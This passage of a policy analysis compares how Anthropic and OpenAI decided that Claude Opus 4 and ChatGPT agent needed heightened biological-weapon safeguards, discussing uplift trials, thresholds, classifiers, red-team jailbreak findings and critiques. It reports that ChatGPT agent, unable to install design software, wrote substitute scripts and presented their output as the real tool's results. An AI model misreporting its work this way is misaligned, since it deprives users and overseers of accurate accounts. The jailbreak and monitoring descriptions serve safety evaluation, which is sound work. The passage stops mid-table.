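All three companies were worried about people with little expertise, but none quantified how much help a model would have to give them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Among a million people with basic training, that range runs from a hundred potential attackers to a million. Anthropic described the attacker a little more precisely, as someone with funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise at the start.

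Anthropic also worded CBRN-3 in two ways within the same document. The summary requires that the model help people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while the detailed definition requires only that it help them in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that helped novices acquire a pathogen but not release it would meet the detailed definition but arguably not the summary.

OpenAI and Anthropic fixed their comparisons to a past year because comparing each new model with whatever was already available would let every release raise the baseline for the next. A series of models could then become very dangerous without any one of them providing much uplift. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so help that people could later get from early chatbots still counts towards the threshold. Anthropic did not say whether its baseline of 2023 online resources included that year's chatbots.

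### What "sufficiently far below" required

Anthropic's October 2024 revision put the burden of proof on the company itself. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model could stay under the ordinary ASL-2 protections only if the company could show that it was unlikely to reach a threshold, barring surprising advances in widely accessible ways of improving a finished model. The case had four parts:

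- a map of the most likely and damaging routes to harm, with a convincing argument that no substantial route was missing;
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, with an explanation of the results;
- a demonstration that researchers with an attacker's likely resources could not get sufficiently useful help from a version without safety training;
- a forecast of how much further training and better techniques would improve the results before the next full round of tests.

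If Anthropic could not make this case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, applying the ASL-3 protections and checking whether the model needed ASL-4. In a footnote, the company acknowledged there might be a "substantial period" when models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk. Anthropic had therefore provided for a precautionary designation seven months before it made one.

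The rule had two weaknesses. Anthropic never said how far below was "sufficiently" far, so the distance was a matter of judgement once the numerical buffer was gone. And although by March 2025 Anthropic expected the higher threshold, CBRN-4, to require ASL-4 protections, it had not yet specified them. It promised to do so before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold.

Anthropic had also softened its commitments for when its safeguards weren't ready. In 2023 it had committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its safeguards. Under the later versions, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those measures were inadequate, the company would withdraw the model or, for a security failure, delete it. It would still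 pause training on an equally capable model until the ASL-3 security measures were in place.

Google DeepMind used early-warning tests, each with an alert level set so that a model would reach it before reaching a Critical Capability Level. Reaching the alert level led to a response plan. OpenAI's rule was less cautious and could leave a model under ordinary protections on evidence that would have required Anthropic to act.

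### Adjusting safeguards to rivals

In 2023 Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from its baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom", and wrote that dangerous models elsewhere would not make its own acceptable. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments.

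By March 2025, Anthropic had given itself more latitude to respond to rivals. It might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

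OpenAI adopted a similar clause two weeks later, under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies if another developer creates or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this. It may then adjust its requirements in that capability area, subject to the conditions described earlier. It must also share information to show that its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

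A reasonable argument for the clause is that if a terrorist can get the same help from an unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm, while legitimate biologists still lose answers they need. But a rival's model may be less capable or harder to obtain, so removing safeguards from a second model could still enable more people to obtain a weapon. Staying stricter than the rival also offers limited protection, because OpenAI's minimum then depends on what a careless developer does.

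The confirmation would also be difficult. OpenAI tests versions of its own models that almost never refuse, but it would not normally have such a version of a competitor's closed model. To use the clause properly, it would have to make a determination about another developer's model with worse evidence than it has about its own.

Even without the clause, rivals could affect OpenAI's decisions, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. The threshold itself doesn't move in either case, because OpenAI still compares capability with the tools of 2021. A model could therefore remain High while OpenAI required less stringent safeguards for that label. By February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a separate appendix for commitments about competitors.

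### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at an AI summit hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea in Seoul, governments asked companies to choose their own thresholds rather than proposing any themselves. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them.

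The companies also promised to assess whether their models had breached those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. The second promise has the form of a red line, but each company set its own thresholds. It was supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", so governments could comment but had no veto.

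The summit spread a practice that the leading developers had already begun. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks the year before, and Google DeepMind published its own days before the summit. The British government had called for such policies from companies in 2023. Anthropic welcomed that call in *Responsible Capability Scaling* and said it was adopting its own policy "unilaterally".

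When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it wrote that the policy helped satisfy the Seoul commitments. But its thresholds triggered safeguards, so passing one did not in itself mean that a model posed an intolerable risk. Under this reading of the commitments, a company has to judge both the model's capability and the strength of its protections before anyone can say that it has crossed a line.

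### Who would apply the thresholds first

Neither the frameworks nor the Seoul commitments required an outside body to approve the first decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair and can make decisions without the group's participation. The board can reverse those decisions, but the framework does not require it to approve them in advance. OpenAI would bring in independent evaluators when it considered deeper testing necessary and such testing was available and feasible.

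Anthropic promised to tell a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2 protections, but it did not have to ask permission. About once a year, it would commission an outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, as it arguably was in its use of "and" and "or" in CBRN-3, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive would decide what it meant.

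Anthropic also admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific CBRN threshold, and it kept a confidential list of the capabilities that would lead it to add protections. It planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A legislator who copied the public wording of CBRN-3 would not get the list that gave that wording much of its practical meaning, though there are good reasons not to publish a guide to the most useful steps in building a weapon.

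Anthropic nevertheless hoped that its policy would be a prototype for other companies and might inform regulators about best practice, and it described its approach as "exportable". Another version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, shortly before the company first released a model under ASL-3 protections that same month.

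## Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 protections, May 2025

That model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed under the ordinary ASL-2 protections. The company explained both decisions in its *System Card* (2025), a report on the models' tests, risks and safeguards. It had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed CBRN-3, the threshold for helping people who have basic technical training. But it could not "clearly rule out" the danger, so it applied the ASL-3 protections as a "precautionary, provisional action".

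### Preparing before the results were in

The decision began with the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic judged that the model was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2 protections, but noticed that it had improved at proxy tasks for weapons work and warned that later models might soon need more protection. After that launch, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wanted the protections ready before it had to use them and expected to need practice at running them.

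Anthropic presented the activation partly as a choice, writing that its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. Anthropic prepared the protections early by choice, but its policy required them once the tests on Opus 4 were inconclusive, because the burden of proof was on showing that the model did not need them.

One internal team tested the models and wrote a report. A second team criticised the report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided. Anthropic tested several versions of each model from different stages of training, and the report included all the scores from every version.

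Anthropic distinguishes between rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, and rule-in tests, which can show that it has crossed one. Rule-in tests are harder to run and usually need human volunteers. Anthropic concentrated on rule-out tests, so a strong model was always more likely to get the result "cannot rule out" than "crossed".

### The bioweapons acquisition trial

The most informative test was a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Anthropic hired the participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed and could use its extended thinking and research tools. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

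The control group scored 25 per cent on average (±13 points), compared with 42 per cent (±11) for participants with Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent (±13) for those with Opus 4. Anthropic expressed the results as uplift, a multiple of the control group's score. It had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would create significant additional risk.

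| Uplift | Equivalent score | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.70 times | 42% | Result for Sonnet 4 |
| 2.53 times | 63% | Result for Opus 4 |
| 2.8 times | 70% | Highest uplift Anthropic considered acceptable |
| 4 times | 100% | Full marks |
| 5 times | 125% | Significant additional risk |

Opus 4 was therefore about seven points inside the range that Anthropic had called acceptable. The company still thought this too close to rule out ASL-3, which was reasonable for such a small trial. At the ends of the reported ranges, the uplift could have been as low as 1.3 times (50 divided by 38) or as high as 6.3 times (76 divided by 12). This range is crude because the two averages are unlikely to have been at opposite extremes, but it includes both of Anthropic's lines. However, every participant made critical errors, including those who used Opus 4.

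In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found the fivefold threshold puzzling. If the maximum score is 100 per cent, even perfect plans would score only four times the control score. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so Ho and Berg wondered whether they could exceed 100 per cent.

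Anthropic also expressed the upper line as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg guessed that it meant the gain divided by the assisted score, which would make 0.8 equivalent to the fivefold line (1 − 1/5 = 0.8). Perfect plans would reach only 0.75 on that definition, or if the term meant the simple difference between the two scores. They could have reached 0.8 if the control group had scored 20 per cent or less, so Anthropic may have chosen the line before it knew how well that group would do.

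The puzzle doesn't affect the conclusion about Opus 4, which depended on the lower line. But if scores were capped at 100 per cent, the trial could not have shown that any model had crossed the threshold, however dangerous it was.

The marking scheme mattered too. According to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a LessWrong post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown an uplift of about 2.1 times on Anthropic's bioweapons evaluations. In May, Anthropic put the same model at 1.53 times under an updated rubric. If both figures come from the same trial, the new rubric alone lowered the result by about twice the gap between Opus 4 and the 2.8 line.

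Even so, most other developers had published nothing comparable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no such trial for the six other companies it covers, although Ho and Berg note that OpenAI had run one with GPT-4.

### Expert red-teaming and virology tests

Anthropic also used red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte spent three days questioning versions of Opus 4 with and without safeguards. They reported on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk, but had no set pass mark. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a bioweapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding. Several of Anthropic's outside testers said Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently"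 from any model they had tested before.

Two long virology tasks tested whether a model with access to software tools could plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish, including designing sequences and writing laboratory protocols. Anthropic developed them with Deloitte and two biosecurity organisations, SecureBio and Signature Science. A score below 50 per cent would rule out ASL-3 capability, a score above 80 per cent would rule it in, and anything between would call for further evaluation. The table gives the results of these tasks and four other tests.

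| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Out below 50%, in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2, success within five attempts | Out below 50%, in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Better than experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
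| Evading DNA screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not met | Not met |
| General laboratory biology | Human level on all four parts | Three of four | Below on at least one |

On the first virology task, Opus 4 scored above the threshold meant to show that a model had the capability. Anthropic said only that the model's performance on the two tasks raised its concern. It may have given more weight to the second task and to the errors in the human trial, but it did not publish a rule for combining conflicting test results. Another developer could not work out from these results alone which scores would have led Anthropic to find that the model had crossed the capability threshold, rather than designate it ASL-3 as a precaution.

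Some of the reassuring results were also weak evidence. On the bioweapons knowledge questions, both new models did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the experts on 18 of the 33 questions, but Anthropic considered the human grading of this test unreliable. The DNA screening test covered ten pathogens, and the models could design fragments that would assemble correctly or fragments that would evade screening, but not fragments that would do both. This was somewhat reassuring, although gene synthesis companies could not rely on later models failing in the same way.

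Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American AI safety institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks and shared only high-level results with the company. The published case for activating ASL-3 was therefore almost entirely about biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

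### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Sonnet 4 helped participants much less than Opus 4 did, and not much more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had. Deloitte's testers also found it similar to the older model. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 remained below the threshold and left it under ASL-2.

This conclusion is less secure than it sounds. On both virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone that was supposed to lead to further evaluation. Anthropic reassured readers that the scores were below the rule-in line, but its policy required it to show that the model was sufficiently far below the capability threshold, and the relevant line for that was the lower one, at 50 per cent. The human trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

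The company also wrote in the system card that Sonnet 4's improvements "remained below" the thresholds of concern, but in the activation report that they "did not approach" them. The second claim is stronger, and the virology scores don't support it well. Anthropic had good evidence that Sonnet 4 was less dangerous than Opus 4, but much weaker evidence that it was safe enough for ASL-2.

### How Anthropic ruled out ASL-4

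Before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to show that the model did not need ASL-4. The relevant threshold, CBRN-4, concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes with expert teams. Anthropic used three kinds of evidence:

- SecureBio's questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, against 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference well within the margin of error.
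- Six computational biology tasks that Anthropic developed with the AI company Faculty. On four of them, every model clearly scored below the rule-out line. Some of the higher scores reflected answers the models had found in the literature or already knew.
- Two days of questioning by one expert in bioengineering and biosecurity. Opus 4 gave some help in at least one place but was about as capable as a Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its safeguards removed.

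The first test was a weak basis for ruling anything out. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score only about 10 per cent, so both models had probably outscored them already, and Anthropic warned that gradual improvement could hide when a model crossed an important threshold. The case depended heavily on Opus 4 being no better at advanced work than its predecessor, and therefore on Anthropic's earlier judgement that the predecessor was far from the threshold. The conclusion was still plausible, because helping a team of experts design new weapons is much harder than helping a novice with known ones. But Anthropic described its work on ASL-4 dangers as preliminary, and a single expert is a narrow basis for such an important decision.

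### The protections

The central protection was a set of classifiers, AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get around a model's safeguards, and not to block single facts that anyone could look up. It added slower monitoring after the fact, rewards for outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted users with legitimate work. To prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. For example, employees needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5 to 10 per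 cent of its staff to work on security, and it reported that 5.2 per cent did.

### What Anthropic disclosed and withheld

Anthropic published enough for outsiders to find the inconsistencies described above. It disclosed:

- the design of the acquisition trial, the average scores and the two uplift thresholds;
- thresholds and results for most of the other biological tests;
- the names of the firms that marked plans, supplied participants or helped to write tests;
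- its doubts about particular tests, including those it considered unreliable or too easy.

It withheld:

- the specific threats it had given priority, so as not to encourage anyone to attempt them;
- Deloitte's rubric and the range of possible scores;
- some thresholds and results that it considered too sensitive to publish;
- the probabilistic model it used to estimate real-world risk from test scores.

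The probabilistic model is the most important omission for anyone who wants to reuse the determination. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and said its best estimates came from this model. Readers without it cannot tell why an uplift of 2.8 times was acceptable. A regulator that adopted the figure would adopt a judgement about acceptable danger without knowing its basis. Anthropic did share its complete assessment with its external testing partners, so a few outsiders could examine more of the case.

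### Epoch AI's criticism

Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies' biological evaluations and concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. They think a low score is a good sign that a model adds little danger, but a high score is ambiguous because the tests leave out much of what makes the real task difficult.

The two omissions that matter most to people who doubt the danger are the manual skill that people learn only by working in a laboratory and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. A written plan tests neither directly. Ho and Berg thought that sceptics might be overstating the need for manual skill. They also noted that people who worry more about the danger could reply that quite a lot of people already have laboratory access. Anthropic had funded longer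 studies of laboratory skills but had no results from them when it released Opus 4.

Ho and Berg also objected to how much readers had to take on trust. Companies have an incentive to test weakly or underreport what they find. Some secrecy is sensible, but publishing the range of possible scores in the acquisition trial would be unlikely to help a terrorist. They also disputed Anthropic's description of the virology test with images as saturated, meaning too easy to show differences between models. Every Claude model Anthropic tested had beaten the experts, but the best score by any model was 43.8 per cent, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

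Anthropic was easier to criticise than its rivals because it had published more. Ho and Berg found no specific risk thresholds from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta for individual biological tests. They counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

Despite these complaints, they judged the activation "largely justified", because the evidence made the danger plausible and they could not rule out ASL-3 capability either. They endorsed the safeguards without confirming that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, had blurred that distinction when he told *Time* that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

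### The late change to the security standard

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The original ASL-3 standard covered theft by employees and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It defined sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill, and included anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

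Anthropic called this a "minor revision". It argued that the danger behind CBRN-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so the standard did not need to stop these insiders. That argument is fair if a thief keeps the model private, but a stolen copy could also spread to large numbers of people. Anthropic still promised protection against organised criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. The amount of protection removed depends on how many employees could request access, which Anthropic did not say.

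The timing made the change look worse. The change may have been an honest correction to an overly broad standard, or Anthropic may have been unable to meet the old wording by the release date. Anthropic published no assessment of its security against the earlier standard, so outsiders could not tell which. This gives later regulators a reason to set the required safeguards before a model is ready, or at least to make developers explain late changes to someone independent.

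### The charge of backpedalling

The journalist Garrison Lovely made a broader accusation in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give warning of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without those tests.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. It also denied that it could change its commitments at any time, saying that the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

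Both sides were partly right. Anthropic had defined CBRN-4 and publicly recorded in the March 2025 policy's changelog that it was dropping the promise about tests. But the summary on its website mentioned only the new commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, so an ordinary reader could easily have missed the change. Anthropic also had not specified the ASL-4 protections that it said Opus 4 did not need.

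The precautionary designation made the dispute harder to settle. One reader of Lovely's article asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the old promise, since it had never said Opus 4 reached the threshold. If a commitment takes effect only when a model has definitely crossed a line, a developer can avoid triggering it by continuing to call its designations "precautionary". A later rule could prevent this by also applying when a developer cannot rule the capability out.

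### Whether Anthropic made a final decision

Anthropic appears never to have replaced its provisional decision on Opus 4 with a final one. In May 2025 it promised to keep evaluating the model and wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. That announcement still contained the words "not yet determined" on 23 November 2026. The system card's list of corrections, which runs to September 2025, covers only footnotes, formatting and some coding results. The log of policy updates contains no final decision on the model up to August 2026.

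Anthropic had little practical reason to settle the question. Leaving the protections in place satisfied its policy, and a final answer would have required a better and more expensive trial of a model that newer ones would soon replace. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review*, a summary of the company's February 2026 policy review, lists continuing difficulty in telling when advanced models cross the thresholds.

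## OpenAI's first High biological designation, June and July 2025

OpenAI made a similar decision eight weeks after Anthropic. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites, run code and read a user's files, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and small improvements were adding up.

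### The June forecast

OpenAI had been warning for months that its models were near the High threshold for biological capability. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published in February for a tool that carries out long internet searches, used the phrase "on the cusp". OpenAI repeated the phrase in April in the system card for o3 and o4-mini. Its Safety Advisory Group determined that both models were below High. The models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but OpenAI considered this a limited risk because such experts already know a great deal.

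On 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) announced that the company expected upcoming models to reach High. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some of the successors to o3 to reach that level. He also said that safeguards that worked 99 per cent of the time would not be good enough, and that the company needed near perfection.

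OpenAI admitted that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how somebody would make a biological weapon. It wanted to decide how much protection was enough before any attack took place. It had already run early versions of its new safeguards on o3, which had exposed faults in the software and in its human reviewers' work.

The forecast gave governments and biosecurity experts a month's notice, whereas a system card published on release day would have given them none. But OpenAI attached no date or test score to the forecast, and would itself decide whether it had come true. OpenAI later made a similar forecast for cyberattacks. In December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could be High in that field too, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

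### The argument from small gains

OpenAI argued that each recent improvement might look minor by itself, but that several together could take a model over the threshold. Suppose the threshold on a test is 50 points, the test cannot reliably detect a difference of less than 5, and four successive models score 42, 45, 48 and 51. A developer that compared each model only with the one before would never find a reason to act, even though the fourth model is over the threshold and 9 points better than the first.

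OpenAI's reasoning avoids that mistake and fits the fixed 2021 baseline in its threshold. If the company waited for one dramatic jump, it might not act until long after its models had become dangerous.

However, it is unclear from this argument which step crosses the threshold. The deep research tool ran on an early version of o3, and ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family. OpenAI therefore judged three closely related systems in five months and put the first two below High. If small gains add up, OpenAI should be able to estimate roughly how much each release contributed and how much room was left before the threshold, but it published neither estimate. It wrote only that steps like these "can" move a model across.

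The timing may have depended partly on whether the safeguards were ready. If OpenAI had called o3 High in April, it would have needed protections that it was still developing. By July it had them, so taking the precaution was much easier. This leaves open whether o3 deserved the same treatment, though it doesn't make the July decision wrong. When OpenAI tested the new safeguards in July, it still labelled o4-mini as a model without High capability.

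The phrase "no definitive evidence" also gives little indication of how likely the capability was. A company could truthfully use it whether it was 10 or 90 per cent sure that its model had a dangerous capability. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, sounded closer to 90 per cent than to 10. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as writing that "the risk is very real", though he accepted that nobody could say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm.

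A regulator could keep the sound part of the argument by choosing one earlier model as a fixed baseline and stating in advance how large a total gain over it would count as High. Without that figure, the argument applies at least as well to every more capable successor. In August, OpenAI used almost the same words when it treated GPT-5 as High.

### What the tests found

The system card reports tests of what the model could do with its safeguards weakened or removed. Most show little or no advance on earlier models.

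| Test | ChatGPT agent | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers on five stages of making a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with browsing also above 20% |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | No higher than earlier models | Average human score of 40% |
| Repairing faulty laboratory protocols, 108 open-ended questions | Highest of the models tested, but below 42% | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% |
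| Knowledge that people usually gain by hands-on work | Between 63% and 80% | 80th-percentile PhD expert 63%, expert consensus 80% |
| World-Class Biology, 10 selected questions | 4 correct | o3 averaged 1.5 |

OpenAI did not treat beating the human average in virology as a sign of High capability, since GPT-4o, a much older model, had also done so. The protocol test shows how fragile some of these comparisons are. In April, a version of o3 that could browse scored 43 per cent, just above the median expert. OpenAI then removed more of the questions or answers that the model might have found online, and o3's score fell below the expert's, though its ability had not changed.

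The clearest gain appeared in SecureBio's tests of the model before release. SecureBio's World-Class Biology questions call for expertise that very few scientists have. It picked ten that depended on a thorough search of the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. A model with o3's 15 per cent chance of success on each question would get four or more right about 5 per cent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But SecureBio had chosen questions that suited the new system's main strength, so the result does not measure how much better the system was at biology in general.

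On 15 hard virology questions that did not draw on this strength, the agent failed, as o3 had. Two other comparisons were unreliable because the product seemed to change during testing and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, with scores lower than o3's. SecureBio also gave the agent practical computer tasks. The agent designed DNA fragments that would assemble correctly in nearly every run, and it partly succeeded at a task about obtaining a pathogen by evading an established control. When it could not install some biological design software, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real tool's results.

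OpenAI also invited seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with a version trained not to refuse. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It performed about as well as a specialist when they asked it for information or help with a problem. It was weaker at carrying out tasks by itself, perhaps because of technical faults and incomplete answers.

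The experts thought the model could greatly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience, by reducing days of reading to minutes. Someone with less experience, such as an undergraduate who knew some biology, would still need practical skills and judgement. The model gave some wrong details that could make even a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts were more worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

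These ratings support the designation less directly than they seem to. The High threshold concerns anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but the experts expected people with more than a basic background to benefit most. Although OpenAI's definition is loose enough that a graduate student might count as a novice, the experts' reservations applied most strongly to the people the threshold describes.

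To test whether the model reached the Critical level, OpenAI had specialists from Signature Science try to get its help with designing new biological threats. The model summarised the published literature well but gave no significant help beyond existing resources, and the specialists rated none of their sessions as Critical.

### The novice quiz

One experiment compared novices with and without ChatGPT agent. Contractors with scientific or technical training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on making anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. They could use search engines for one quiz and had ChatGPT agent for the other.

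| Topic | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect. It had designed the study to detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a smaller one. For abrin, the gain was 5.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly −3 to 15.

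The contractors also used the ordinary product interface with its safeguards on, so the quiz tested the safeguards and could not show what the model would do without them. Of the published experiments, this one came closest to the threshold's wording, because it compared novices who had the model with novices who had only older tools. OpenAI would have learned more about High capability by repeating the experiment with the version that did not refuse.

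OpenAI nevertheless cited the quiz as evidence that users were unlikely to assemble dangerous knowledge from many harmless-looking answers. An hour-long quiz is weak support for that claim, because OpenAI itself said a real attacker would need to question the model for weeks or months.

### The safeguards

OpenAI divided biological content into three categories. The model was supposed to refuse any help with weapons, give only general answers about research that could help or harm, and explain basic science freely. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biology, and a second model selected which answers to block. OpenAI also used human reviewers, banned suspicious accounts, paid outsiders who found jailbreaks, and planned fuller access for vetted scientists.

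These measures covered more than the High threshold required. OpenAI's advisers had identified a second danger, that the model would help experts make and use known biological threats, and the company decided to guard against that too.

In tests, the fast classifier caught 96 per cent of biology content. On a deliberately difficult set, the second model caught 84 per cent of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. That is well short of the near perfection Heidecke wanted, although the cases were unusually hard and an attacker would also have to get past the other layers.

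The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI fixed all seven and promised to give the institute the updated system for further testing, but the system card gives no results from a second round. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on the system and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. It still thought ChatGPT agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than comparable models it had tested.

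OpenAI disclosed much less about protection against theft. The card does not plainly state that the company's security controls met the standard its framework sets for High models. Most of its security passage repeats what the June announcement said about protecting models still below High. An outsider could not tell whether the designation had changed OpenAI's security.

### How people received it

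Some press reports presented the precautionary label as a finding. The *Fortune* headline on Nolan's article said the agent could aid bioweapons development, and the article said the label meant that the model "can" give novices meaningful assistance. It later reported that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence, but a reader who stopped early would have taken away a stronger claim than the company had made. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) was more careful, writing that the model might raise the risk. It also quoted a complaint by Transformer, a publication about AI, that people were "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

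Biosecurity specialists at NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wanted others to copy the decision. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran recommended it as a model for developers in companies and universities. She particularly praised OpenAI for using the High label without definitive evidence of the danger. This is an early example of treating a determination as a precedent. Teran wanted others to follow OpenAI's decision to act under uncertainty, but she did not claim that its finding about the model was correct. She also left several questions open, including how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how OpenAI would vet scientists for fuller access.

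Critics objected that outsiders could not check OpenAI's reasoning. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that OpenAI never explained how it concluded that its models were "on the cusp", or which results would have changed its mind. The July card does not explain this either. It compares scores with those of human experts but does not give the preset scores that the framework calls for.

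*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* examines four companies that had begun to rely on safeguards against biological risk, and finds that their claims about security against hackers are either missing or dubious and that some of their protections against misuse are opaque. Its author expects more powerful models to bring harder problems, and is therefore worried by how the companies have handled these.

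The praise and the criticism are compatible because Teran was judging whether OpenAI should have acted, while the critics were judging whether anyone could verify its assessment. The case for acting is good, because the likely harm from a false alarm was that some biologists would get less useful answers. However, nobody outside the company could verify the assessment from what it had published.

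### The two determinations compared

Anthropic and OpenAI reached the same outcome under different rules.

| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
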